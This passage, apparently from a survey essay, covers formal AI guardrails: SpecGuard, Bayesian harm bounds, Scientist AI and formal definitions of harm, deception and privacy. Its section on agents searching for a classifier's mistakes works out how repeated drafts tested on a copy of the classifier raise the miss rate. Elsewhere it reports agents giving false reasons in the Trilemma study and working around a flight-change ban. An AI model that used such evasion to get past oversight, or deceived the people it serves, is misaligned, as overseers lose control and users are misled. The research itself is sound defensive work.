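SpecGuard applies this advice to conversations between a user and a chatbot. It holds each reply back until it has checked whether releasing it would complete a forbidden pattern. It has 15 predicates: six about the user's message, seven about the reply and two about the history. Ten temporal rules combine them. Four rules cover a single exchange, and six link one exchange to the next. One of the single-exchange rules describes this forbidden pattern:

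F ( harmful aim ∧ request for steps ∧ substantive content ∧ procedural detail ∧ ¬effective refusal )

F means "at some point in the conversation". The first two predicates describe the user's message, and the other three describe the reply. Every rule sets off an alarm only if the chatbot gives substantive help, so a harmful request alone is not enough.

Li and colleagues wrote SpecGuard's predicates by hand rather than training a model to learn them. The predicates rely on 52 text matchers that look for particular kinds of wording, and six more that connect related pieces of text. Fixed conditions determine which combinations of matches make a predicate true. The predicate for detailed assistance, for example, is true only if the matchers find a relevant topic, a procedure and specific parameters in the same stretch of text, and no effective refusal. An engineer can trace every alarm to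 the words that caused it, which is rarely possible with a trained classifier.

The researchers tested SpecGuard on 10,075 recorded dialogues and compared it with four trained guard models:

| Test set | Harmful dialogues SpecGuard detected | SpecGuard's false alarms | Highest detection by a guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% |
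| SafeMTData, English | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% |

The last test set labels any complete attempt to obtain harmful help as harmful, even if the chatbot finally refused. The guard models judged each exchange separately, which put them at a disadvantage when the evidence was spread over several exchanges. But this explains only part of the difference, because SpecGuard's four single-exchange rules alone achieved F1 scores, which combine detection with precision, of 0.975, 0.899 and 0.877 on the three sets, while no guard model scored above 0.76. Adding the six linking rules raised SpecGuard's scores to 0.981, 0.942 and 0.939. Most of its advantage therefore came from the predicates rather than the temporal logic.

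Li and colleagues prove that their monitor raises an alarm exactly when the extracted trace matches a forbidden pattern. They state that this guarantee applies to the extracted trace, whether or not the matchers read the text correctly. The test used dialogues recorded in advance, so nobody was trying to evade these particular matchers. They acknowledge that publishing the rules could help people evade them.

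False alarms matter more when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. At the English SafeDialBench rates, SpecGuard would catch 97 of them but also stop about 10,700 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Ordinary conversations would probably trigger fewer false alarms than the benchmark's, but the rate would have to fall a long way before most alarms were genuine.

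### Blocking an action when a plausible theory predicts harm

A true-or-false predicate discards the classifier's uncertainty. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) keep that uncertainty and use it to decide what to block. They consider many theories of the world that all fit the evidence. One is true, but nobody knows which. Following the majority of theories could mean ignoring the true one. Acting on the most alarming prediction would be safe, but with enough theories, at least one will always predict disaster. So they remove theories that have become too implausible, then act on the most alarming prediction that remains.

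In the mathematical version, each theory predicts both the observations and the probability that an action does harm. Each has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates into a posterior as data arrive. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at every time and for every proposed action x:

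P(harm | x, true theory) ≤ max over kept theories i of P(harm | x, theory i),

provided that α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

The proof starts from the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior does not rise on average. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. If it never does, the posterior always stays above α. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always passes the test for staying on the committee. The committee's highest prediction is then at least as high as the true theory's.

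Suppose there are three theories about how customers will react to a refund message, with posterior probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. The chance of harm is 0.1% under the first, 2% under the second and 20% under the third. With α = 0.1, the third theory is excluded, the bound is 2%, and a gatekeeper with a 5% limit allows the message. With α = 0.01, the third theory stays, the bound is 20%, and the gatekeeper blocks the message. If the theories started out equally probable, the guarantee holds with only about 70% confidence at α = 0.1 and about 97% at α = 0.01. With a million equally probable theories, 99% confidence requires an α below one in a hundred million, so even very improbable theories can determine the bound.

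Estimating the probability of harm is attractive for vague concepts because developers don't have to write down a safety constraint, and the posterior can represent doubt about what "harm" means. Developers do need a process that produces evidence about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. The approach also requires that the true theory be among those considered and that the guardrail calculate the posteriors exactly.

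The experiment used a game in which an agent chose among ten slot-machine arms for up to 25 turns. Higher payouts were better, but a payout above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the game. There were 1,024 equally probable theories about the payouts, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averaged the theories' predictions.

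By the condition above, 95% confidence with 1,024 theories requires α to be below about 0.00005, and at that level the guardrail is extremely cautious. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit on risk was 10% per turn, since taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93% chance of at least one explosion. The game tested the calculation but not the learning of a vague concept, because it defined "harm" as a number above a threshold.

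### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that could supply such estimates. It is meant to predict events without having goals of its own. In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero launched with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave the detailed safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In their design, most sentences enter the training data as claims, such as "the airline's website stated that refunds take seven days". From each claim, the model has to infer the probability of the underlying fact, here that refunds do take seven days. A user can then ask about the fact itself, not what people would say about it. Training never rewards the model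 for the consequences of its answers, so it has no direct incentive to steer events.

A guardrail compares two predictions for each proposed output. With H as the harmful event and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), it withholds the output if

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ c.

For example, if releasing a message raises the probability of H from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.7. People describe H in ordinary language, and the predictor is supposed to assign a probability to each possible reading.

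The main theorem concerns the danger that training produces a dishonest predictor, one that underestimates harm so that harmful outputs get through. It has the form

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If C exists, the inequality follows in a few lines, so the argument depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

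They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns. If the guardrail had to make a separate error on every turn, each with a probability of 1%, the combined probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They note that this figure depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem does not require. The assumption matters a great deal here because a general tendency to underrate emotional dependence could cause all 10,000 errors.

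The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, adversarial queries or agents built on top of the predictor. Many outputs that each pass the guardrail could add up to harm, so developers would have to establish separately that the whole sequence is acceptable. The paper also does not settle what H should be. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They add that H need not be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. This is fair for the predictor, which nobody trains to avoid H. It is less reassuring for a separate agent that has to get its actions past the guardrail, because that agent does optimise against H.

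Progress so far has been mostly theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists guarding frontier AI systems as an intended use and proposes experiments to test the assumptions. Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate goal was a guardrail companies could attach to existing models. The research list that LawZero published on its website in November 2026 included theory and a study of whether language models detect interference with their internal activity, but no test of a guardrail.

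### How well current models predict harm

Language models can already forecast the results of an action, though without a Bayesian bound. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using four models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. In one setting, the agent received the forecast only as advice. In another, a gate blocked any action forecast to cause harm, and the agent had to revise it. The table compares agents without forecasts to agents with the gate.

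| Model | Workflows: safety score | Workflows: completion score | Household tasks completed with confirmed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made every model safer on the workflows, but on the household tasks it helped only Gemini. It also used about six times as many tokens on the workflows and three times as many on the household tasks. Forecasts given only as advice lowered the workflow safety score for two of the four models.

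Zhao and colleagues then examined the forecasts themselves. A model could have good overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky actions, because most actions were harmless and easy to label. Forecasts of safety also became much worse as the model predicted further ahead. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so the forecasts' content can't explain all of the benefit. Part of it may come from pausing and making a second attempt.

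These systems do not implement the 2024 bound, so their failures don't refute it, but the failures show how far today's forecasts are from the exact posteriors the bound assumes.

### More than one idea of harm fits the same data

Critics of learned concepts also doubt that human judgements contain enough information. In reward learning, developers collect people's choices between outputs and train a model to give higher scores, or rewards, to the outputs people prefer. But many reward functions can explain the same choices. Suppose R₁ penalises misleading a customer and R₂ penalises provoking a complaint. If every misled customer in the data complained, and nobody else did, both fit the data D equally well. By Bayes' rule,

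P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(R₁) / P(R₂)] × [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)].

The last factor is 1, so the data do not change the odds between R₁ and R₂, and more data of the same kind would not change them either. But an agent that learns to mislead customers who never complain should act differently under R₁ than under R₂.

Human error adds another ambiguity. A reviewer who approves a confusing message late in a shift may have liked it or may have been tired. A model can fit that choice by assuming either a careful reviewer whose reward function favors the message or a careless reviewer whose reward function does not.

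The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a closely similar example. In one theory, H means that harm has occurred, and in another, that somebody has recorded harm. Both theories predict the same data as long as the recording works. If it fails, the data fit the second theory better, even though it is wrong, because the data come from the records.

They reply that a guardrail doesn't have to choose between the two theories. If α is small enough, both will, with high probability, remain in the set of theories it uses until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly allow a distribution over specifications when nobody can write a single adequate one.

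This answer works well when the rival readings agree about most useful actions. It works less well for "misleading", because on one possible reading any omission misleads, and a guardrail that applied that reading would block nearly every message. Someone therefore has to decide which readings to include, and that decision can't be made from the original data alone. Better data can still remove some ambiguities. For example, the airline could distinguish R₁ from R₂ by interviewing customers who did not complain.

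### Messages unlike the training examples

An error rate measured on test messages applies to new messages only if they are similar to the test messages. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. This record is evidence of a low failure rate only until other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should assume such changes will happen, partly because powerful AI will itself create unfamiliar situations.

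The airline could cause a shift by introducing a basic economy fare with one free change. The sentence "basic economy tickets cannot be changed" would then be misleading, even though it was true in all the training data. Performance can also vary between collections of text. With the same rules, SpecGuard's false-alarm rate was almost four times as high on the English SafeDialBench as on the Chinese one.

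Defenders of the Bayesian approach reply that a good predictor should give uncertain predictions in unfamiliar cases, and the gatekeeper can then block the action or ask a person. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define a failure of caution as a case where the predictor assigns near-certainty to something that the ideal posterior leaves uncertain. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, assuming the predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in use.

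"Rare" means rare among the queries the predictor receives. The paper notes that any predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some unusual queries. This may be acceptable for ordinary customers' questions, but an agent chooses its own proposals and could concentrate on the unusual cases.

### When an agent searches for the classifier's mistakes

Goodhart's law applies to a learned predicate because the predicate is a proxy for human judgement. Suppose an agent searches for useful messages that a classifier rates as low in harm. Some of the messages it finds will in fact do little harm, but for others the classifier will have greatly underestimated the harm. The harder the agent searches, the more its results tend to be of the second kind.

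The agent can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes without intending to deceive anyone. If developers reward it for completed tasks while the gatekeeper is running, training reinforces whatever gets through, including actions the classifier wrongly approves. OSGuard's feedback lets a well-meaning agent correct an action, but any other agent can use it to work out what to change to get past the gatekeeper.

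The July 2026 break-in and Claude Opus 4.5's workarounds for the ban on flight changes both fit this pattern. Bengio and colleagues also point to sycophancy, where a model gives users undeserved approval. They argue that training on evaluators' preferences rewards a model for its effects on the evaluators. These cases make it unsafe to assume that a harm classifier's miss rate will stay constant under pressure, though they don't show how quickly it rises.

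An illustrative calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful proposals and the classifier misses each one independently with probability 0.1%. The chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If selection raises the miss rate to 5%, the chance becomes

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

An agent could produce that increase with little search. If it could test about 51 independent drafts of each proposal on a copy of the classifier and submit any draft that passed, the miss rate per proposal would rise to 1 − 0.999⁵¹ ≈ 5%. Real drafts resemble one another, so the agent might need more drafts than this, though it might need fewer if it learned from each rejection.

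The airline can respond by keeping the classifier out of the agent's reach, limiting retries and suspending an agent after its first blocked proposal. With suspension in this example, a harmful proposal gets through only if the classifier misses the first one, so the chance of any miss falls from 9.5% to 0.1%, or from 99.4% to 5%. But the airline can't always distinguish a caught attempt from a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of honest messages, an honest agent would be suspended after about 33 messages on average.

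### Which guarantees survive an agent that adapts

Suppose the airline tests its classifier on 3,000 misleading messages and it misses none. If future misleading messages come from the same source, the airline can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. Once the agent starts choosing messages for their chance of passing, they no longer come from that source and the figure no longer applies. Other guarantees fare differently:

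| Guarantee | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate measured on test messages | No | The agent changes which messages arrive |
| Proof that no flagged message goes out | Yes | It holds for every message, but doesn't limit misses |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024: bound for independent data | No | It assumes that observations keep coming from one fixed distribution |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024: bound for all times and actions | Yes, if its assumptions hold | It allows earlier events to influence later data |
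| Bengio and colleagues, 2026: bound on dangerous predictors | Not for this threat | It concerns the predictor's own training and leaves out adversarial queries |

The 2024 bound for all times and actions is the only one in the table that limits the probability of harm while the agent adapts. It covers every action at once, so it still holds when the agent chooses an unusual one. But the bound requires the true theory to describe the whole stream of data, including any changes in the agent's behaviour, and to have a high enough prior probability.

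The bound also holds only for an exact calculation, which nobody can carry out for a general agent. A working guardrail would use a neural network to approximate the posteriors and to search for the plausible theory under which harm is most likely. An agent could then look for actions where the network's estimate falls below the true bound. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how developers can ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

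## Whether harm, deception and privacy can be defined formally

A guardrail that estimates the probability of harm needs a definition of harm, and Scientist AI leaves people to supply one in ordinary language. Philosophers and computer scientists have published formal definitions of harm, deception and the proper handling of personal information, and a program can evaluate some of them. If those definitions are good enough, the sceptics are wrong to treat these concepts as impossible to specify formally.

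### Harm as a comparison

The most widely accepted account in philosophy is that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Let a be the action, x the circumstances, y the outcome, and U a number for how good an outcome is for the person affected. Let ā be a default action to compare with. The harm is then

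h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)},

summed over every outcome y\* that the default might have led to. Each term is the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if they would not have been, weighted by how probable that outcome is given what actually happened.

Their leading example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments 80% of patients survive, so the survival rate doesn't distinguish them. With "no treatment" as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, because nobody who dies would have lived without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because it kills a fifth of the patients who would have recovered on their own.

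Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from causes instead. An event X = x that leads to outcome o harms a person if there is an alternative x′ such that

- H1: u(o) < d, and
- H2: X = x rather than X = x′ caused o rather than some outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o).

Here u is the person's utility and d is a default utility, roughly the well-being they could expect. The harm is strict if it also meets a third condition, H3, which is that the alternative x′ would not in fact have led to an outcome worse than o.

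"Caused" has a technical meaning in H2, which allows the modeller to hold other facts at their actual values. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so if we only compare the two outcomes, the heart attack did him no harm. But if the modeller removes the heart attack and holds fixed that the cannonball killed nobody, Batman lives, so the heart attack was a cause of his death and harmed him.

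Both definitions need a default because otherwise every failure to help would count as harm. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Not tipping a waiter has the same causal structure, and only the default, d, changes between countries. Beckers and colleagues think that the waiter has a complaint in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in much of Europe.

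Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave that choice to the practitioner, just as the designers of a drug trial decide whether to compare a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

### An email about a £200 refund

Suppose a customer pays an airline £200 for an upgrade, and the airline seats her in economy. She can have the £200 back if she claims it within a month, but she doesn't know this. When she writes to complain about the seat, the airline's agent replies that upgrades depend on availability and that upgrade fees are not normally refundable. Both statements are true, but the email leaves out the exception that covers her, and she never claims the refund.

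Measure her utility in pounds, so that her actual outcome is 0. If the default is to send no email, and she would not have claimed then either, the harm is

h = max{0, 0 − 0} = £0.

If the default is a full email that mentions the exception, and she would have claimed after reading it, the harm is

h = max{0, 200 − 0} = £200.

The causal definition gives the same two answers. Let X take the values "no email", "selective email" and "full email". H2 holds, because sending the selective email rather than the full one caused her to go without the money. Whether H1 holds depends on d, which here means whether she could expect to get her £200 back. The result also depends on the range of X. If the modeller leaves out "full email", H2 fails and there is no harm under any choice of d.

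Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer's model contains two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and in that model the car harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob adds a third option, warning him in time, and claims that he would have steered clear. In his model, the harm is strict. The definition shows exactly where the two sides differ, which is all its inventors intend it to do.

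That is still useful. Under either definition, pointing out that the email's sentences are true does not excuse it. Either definition also narrows the argument over whether the email was "really" harmful to what the agent should have sent and what the customer would have done.

The first is a question of entitlement. Richens and colleagues point out that a shop clerk who withholds golf clubs from a customer who has already paid for them harms that customer, because the default is now to hand them over. The £200 looks much more like the prepaid clubs than like Batman's gift. An airline would set too broad a standard if it avoided the question by always taking the most helpful possible email as the default. An email saying that a rival flies the same route for £150 less would also have helped her, so by that standard the agent harms every customer to whom it doesn't recommend a competitor.

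The second question is factual, and experiments answer only part of it. Suppose silence is the default, and a trial finds that 30% of such customers claim if they get no email and 20% claim if they get the selective one. The customers harmed are those who would have claimed after silence but don't claim after the email. They make up at least 10% of customers, but could make up 30% if the email also prompted a different 20% to claim who otherwise wouldn't have. The expected harm is therefore between £20 and £60 per customer. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because no customer can both receive the email and not receive it. Only a causal model of how customers decide would narrow it. A cautious gatekeeper could use the £60 figure, since Richens and colleagues note that an upper bound on the harm can be calculated without knowing the full model.

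Engineers can already use the formula where the default is obvious. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that narrows an expert's choice to a set of likely answers. The natural default is the expert working alone, so the system does harm when the expert would have been right without it but is wrong with it. The method looks for settings that keep the expected harm below a limit the user chooses.

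### Where the two definitions disagree

The two groups also disagree about the definition itself. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank and two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier was going to die either way, so the officer seems to have done him no harm. But the causal definition allows one to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so by this definition, the officer harmed the soldier.

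Beckers and colleagues raise an objection in the other direction, in which a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula compares the treatment with itself and finds no harm. The reply is that the default here should be no treatment. This gives the right answer, but it also shows how much the result depends on choosing the default well.

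Two cases from Richens and colleagues are harder to cover with a single formula. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The causal equations are identical, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case, and many would say that she did not in the second. The proposed solution requires one more input from the user, who must choose which causal paths count. Alice's effect on Eve is then left out of the theft and included in the shooting.

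These are odd cases, and an airline could adopt either definition without meeting one for years. The default matters every day.

### Deception and the reference policy

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception in 2023, using structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events and players' choices affect one another and the players' payoffs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

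1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition describes beliefs and intentions entirely through behaviour. T believes φ if T acts as though it had seen that φ is true, and would have acted differently on seeing that φ is false. S intends an outcome if it prefers its policy to some alternative because of that outcome. The test is whether S would have been content with the alternative if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

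In their example, an army is strong with probability 0.9, and it can defend or retreat. Its enemy sees only that choice and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits it, which for a weak army is retreating. A weak army scores 1 if it retreats, because the enemy attacks, and 2 if it bluffs by defending. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and score 3. All three conditions therefore hold, since the weak army defends to prevent an attack, the enemy wrongly acts as though the army were strong, and the army knows it is weak.

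Sahbane and colleagues then built a small gatekeeper from the definition. It tests a policy in every possible situation and, if it finds any deception, keeps an honest reference policy instead. In two toy games, it produced agents that were honest and scored as well as an honest agent can. The games have a single step and a few situations, and the researchers warn that exhaustive testing may become intractable in larger games.

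For the refund email, φ is "I can't get my £200 back". The customer believes this, since she would claim if she learned otherwise, and the agent knows from the fare rules that it is false. Whether the agent deceived her therefore depends on its intention, which is judged against a reference policy. If the reference policy is to send the full email, and the agent would have been happy to send that email to a customer who was certain not to claim, then it chose the selective version to prevent a claim, and it deceived her. If it would have sent the selective version anyway because it is shorter, it did not deceive her, although she loses the same £200. If the reference policy is silence, her decision is the same whether or not the agent writes, so it can't be the agent's reason for writing. The result depends on the reference policy, as it depends on the default in the case of harm, and somebody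 has to choose it.

Researchers who test language models usually leave intention out of their definitions of deception, because a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what it intends. *AgentDecept* (2026) counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact was material, and the user was left with a false understanding. The refund email seems to meet all three criteria. Materiality is easy to judge for £200 but harder for £2 or a few loyalty points.

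Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, count misdirection by true statements as deception if the speaker gives another reason in place of the real one. They had AI agents divide up work for a four-person team on a simulated Slack. Private messages revealed that two employees refused to work with a colleague after repeated harassment. One of the two had to be paired with him, and the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for concrete reasons. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the pairing, and 107 of those gave a false reason or a misleading true one.

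Another language model made these judgments, so the verdicts depend partly on how that model interprets a conversation. In one version of the experiment, the researchers planted a meeting request that Alice's agent could use as an excuse, so the judge only had to check whether the agent cited it. This method works well in an experiment whose designers know every possible excuse in advance.

### Privacy norms in temporal logic

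Privacy has the most developed formal treatment of the three, largely because of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In her theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to her doctor but not to her employer. A norm specifies who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as consent or confidentiality. Nissenbaum (2007) offers this as a framework for evaluating flows of information, not as a full definition of privacy.

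Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed such norms in temporal logic, which can state that one event must come before or after another. Their language covers many of the notions of privacy in American laws on health, finance and children's data. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, describe a later logic in which the team wrote out the whole of two of these laws, including HIPAA, which governs medical records. A simplified rule in that style is

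send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ health_data(m, q) → [ doctor(p₂, q) ∧ purpose(m, treatment) ] ∨ consented_earlier(q)

In words, if p₁ sends p₂ a message m containing health data about q, then either p₂ is q's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or q has already consented.

Each predicate can be true, false or unknown. Suppose a hospital sends Dr Lee a message m containing Alice's blood test. The log shows the message and its type, the staff database shows that Lee is her doctor, and there is no record of consent. No database records why the hospital really sent the message, so its purpose is unknown. The checking program removes everything it can settle and returns the rest, purpose(m, treatment), for a human auditor to decide.

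Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) estimated in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* that a program could settle every condition in 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses on disclosing information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. In the remaining 43 clauses, about half the total, people would have to settle more than 20% of the conditions. The conditions that need people concern purposes, beliefs and professional judgment. For example, a hospital may report a death to the police if it suspects a crime, but the logic can only represent that suspicion as a predicate that a person must mark true or false.

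The law had already specified which information flows were acceptable. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that the 2006 framework takes the norm as an input. Later researchers have tried to get norms from surveys. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, translated users' expectations into Datalog, the language that FORGE uses for its policies. A survey can establish that 70% of people find a disclosure acceptable, but somebody must still decide whether that is enough when the data belongs to the other 30%.

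Recent tests of AI agents mostly take the norms as given and measure whether agents follow them. In *Trilemma*, 71% of agents disclosed the employee's private wish to avoid Bob when their instructions didn't mention confidentiality, 29% did so under a general instruction to keep secrets, and 1% under a strong and specific one. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary applications and must share some information while withholding the rest. It attributes their leaks to including more information than the task requires. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark that showed a gap between the privacy norms models could state and how they acted when carrying out instructions. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose theirs.

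These results are a good argument for putting a gatekeeper outside the agent. They are weaker evidence about whether anyone can specify privacy, because the researchers wrote the right answer into each scenario. In one scenario, Alice tells a colleague that she is unprepared for one of the tasks and that she might mention it to the team. Taraz and colleagues treated this as confidential, but acknowledged that the norm may vary between cultures and individuals.

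### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have long dealt with rules whose wording doesn't settle every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he traced it to two human limits. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. For example, nobody has to weigh the park's quiet against a child's enjoyment until someone drives a toy car there.

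Lon Fuller, Hart's best-known critic on this point, asked whether the rule would exclude a working army truck that local patriots wanted to put on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but whoever wrote the rule probably did not want to keep it out. Fuller concluded that even seemingly clear cases depend on the rule's purpose.

Vagueness is a different and easier problem. One rule that Garg and colleagues formalise requires an institution to answer a person's request for her own records as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. "Feasible" is vague, and their system leaves a person to judge it. The 30-day limit is somewhat arbitrary, but a program can apply it, although this leads to a few questionable decisions in cases close to the limit.

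A number can't remove open texture, because a word that is clear in every known case may become unclear in a new one. Suppose the airline responds to the refund problem with the rule "tell the customer about any refund due". The rule is clear enough until customers have their own AI agents to read their mail. If the airline's agent mentions the refund only in an attachment that the customer's software skips, it is unclear whether the agent has told the customer.

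A judge who meets such a case can notice that it is strange and ask what the rule was for. A formal rule returns "allow" or "block" for the toy car just as it does for the lorry, without flagging the toy car as unusual, so people notice the rule's open texture only after it has produced a wrong decision. Adding a third value, "unknown", helps only with predicates that the designer has already marked as doubtful.

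### Claims that harm cannot be specified

Some researchers think the difficulty is a mathematical limit. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, treats the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless as a random quantity O, and the specification as another quantity I. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about which cases are harmful. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The central theorem is that, whenever harm is external to the specification,

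I(O; I) < H(O),

so some uncertainty always remains.

The proof sketch doesn't establish this. Its first step assumes the conclusion, that O contains information the specification lacks because O is external. The airline provides a counterexample. Let O be whether a passenger has flown, with even odds, and let I be an accurate database entry. The flight is external to the database, yet the entry removes all the uncertainty, so I(O; I) = H(O) = 1 bit. Information theory guarantees only that I(O; I) ≤ H(O). Young (2025) says in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the strict inequality, I(O; I) < H(O), follows from the data processing inequality, the principle that processing data cannot add information about its source, but that principle also gives only "less than or equal".

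Disagreement between reviewers does limit how closely any rule can match their judgments. Suppose that two reviewers know all the facts and still disagree about 10% of messages. Any rule that gives one answer per message must contradict one of them on each of those messages, so its disagreement rate, averaged over the two reviewers, is at least 5%, however much data is used to design it. The same limit applies to a human supervisor.

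Young also measures the ambiguity of words. If half of all people think "misleading" covers omissions and half don't, Young calls this one bit of semantic entropy, and conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with such a concept. An airline can remove the ambiguity by stipulating a meaning, as statutes do in their definitions sections. The rule is then definite, and the customers who will still reject the stipulated meaning are objecting to the airline's decision.

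The later paper adds that a simplified version of checking one's own interpretation of a text is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. This result is about the worst case, and it concerns whether any consistent interpretation exists, not whether the interpretation is the one people meant. Beckers and colleagues say that deciding whether there is harm under their definition is also intractable in general, but they expect realistic models to be small enough for a computer to try every possibility.

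These arguments apply to rules for people as well as specifications for machines. Young opens with medicine, where doctors have promised to do no harm for over two thousand years and still disagree about whether some treatments break the promise. If incompleteness made a gatekeeper's specification unusable, it would also make the Hippocratic oath, the criminal code and the rules of every profession unusable. Those codes are incomplete, as Hart argued, but people still use them because courts and disciplinary boards decide the hard cases.

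Datta and colleagues similarly concluded that checks made before a disclosure cannot enforce all of privacy law, because some of the necessary information is not yet available. They therefore designed audits to run after the disclosure.

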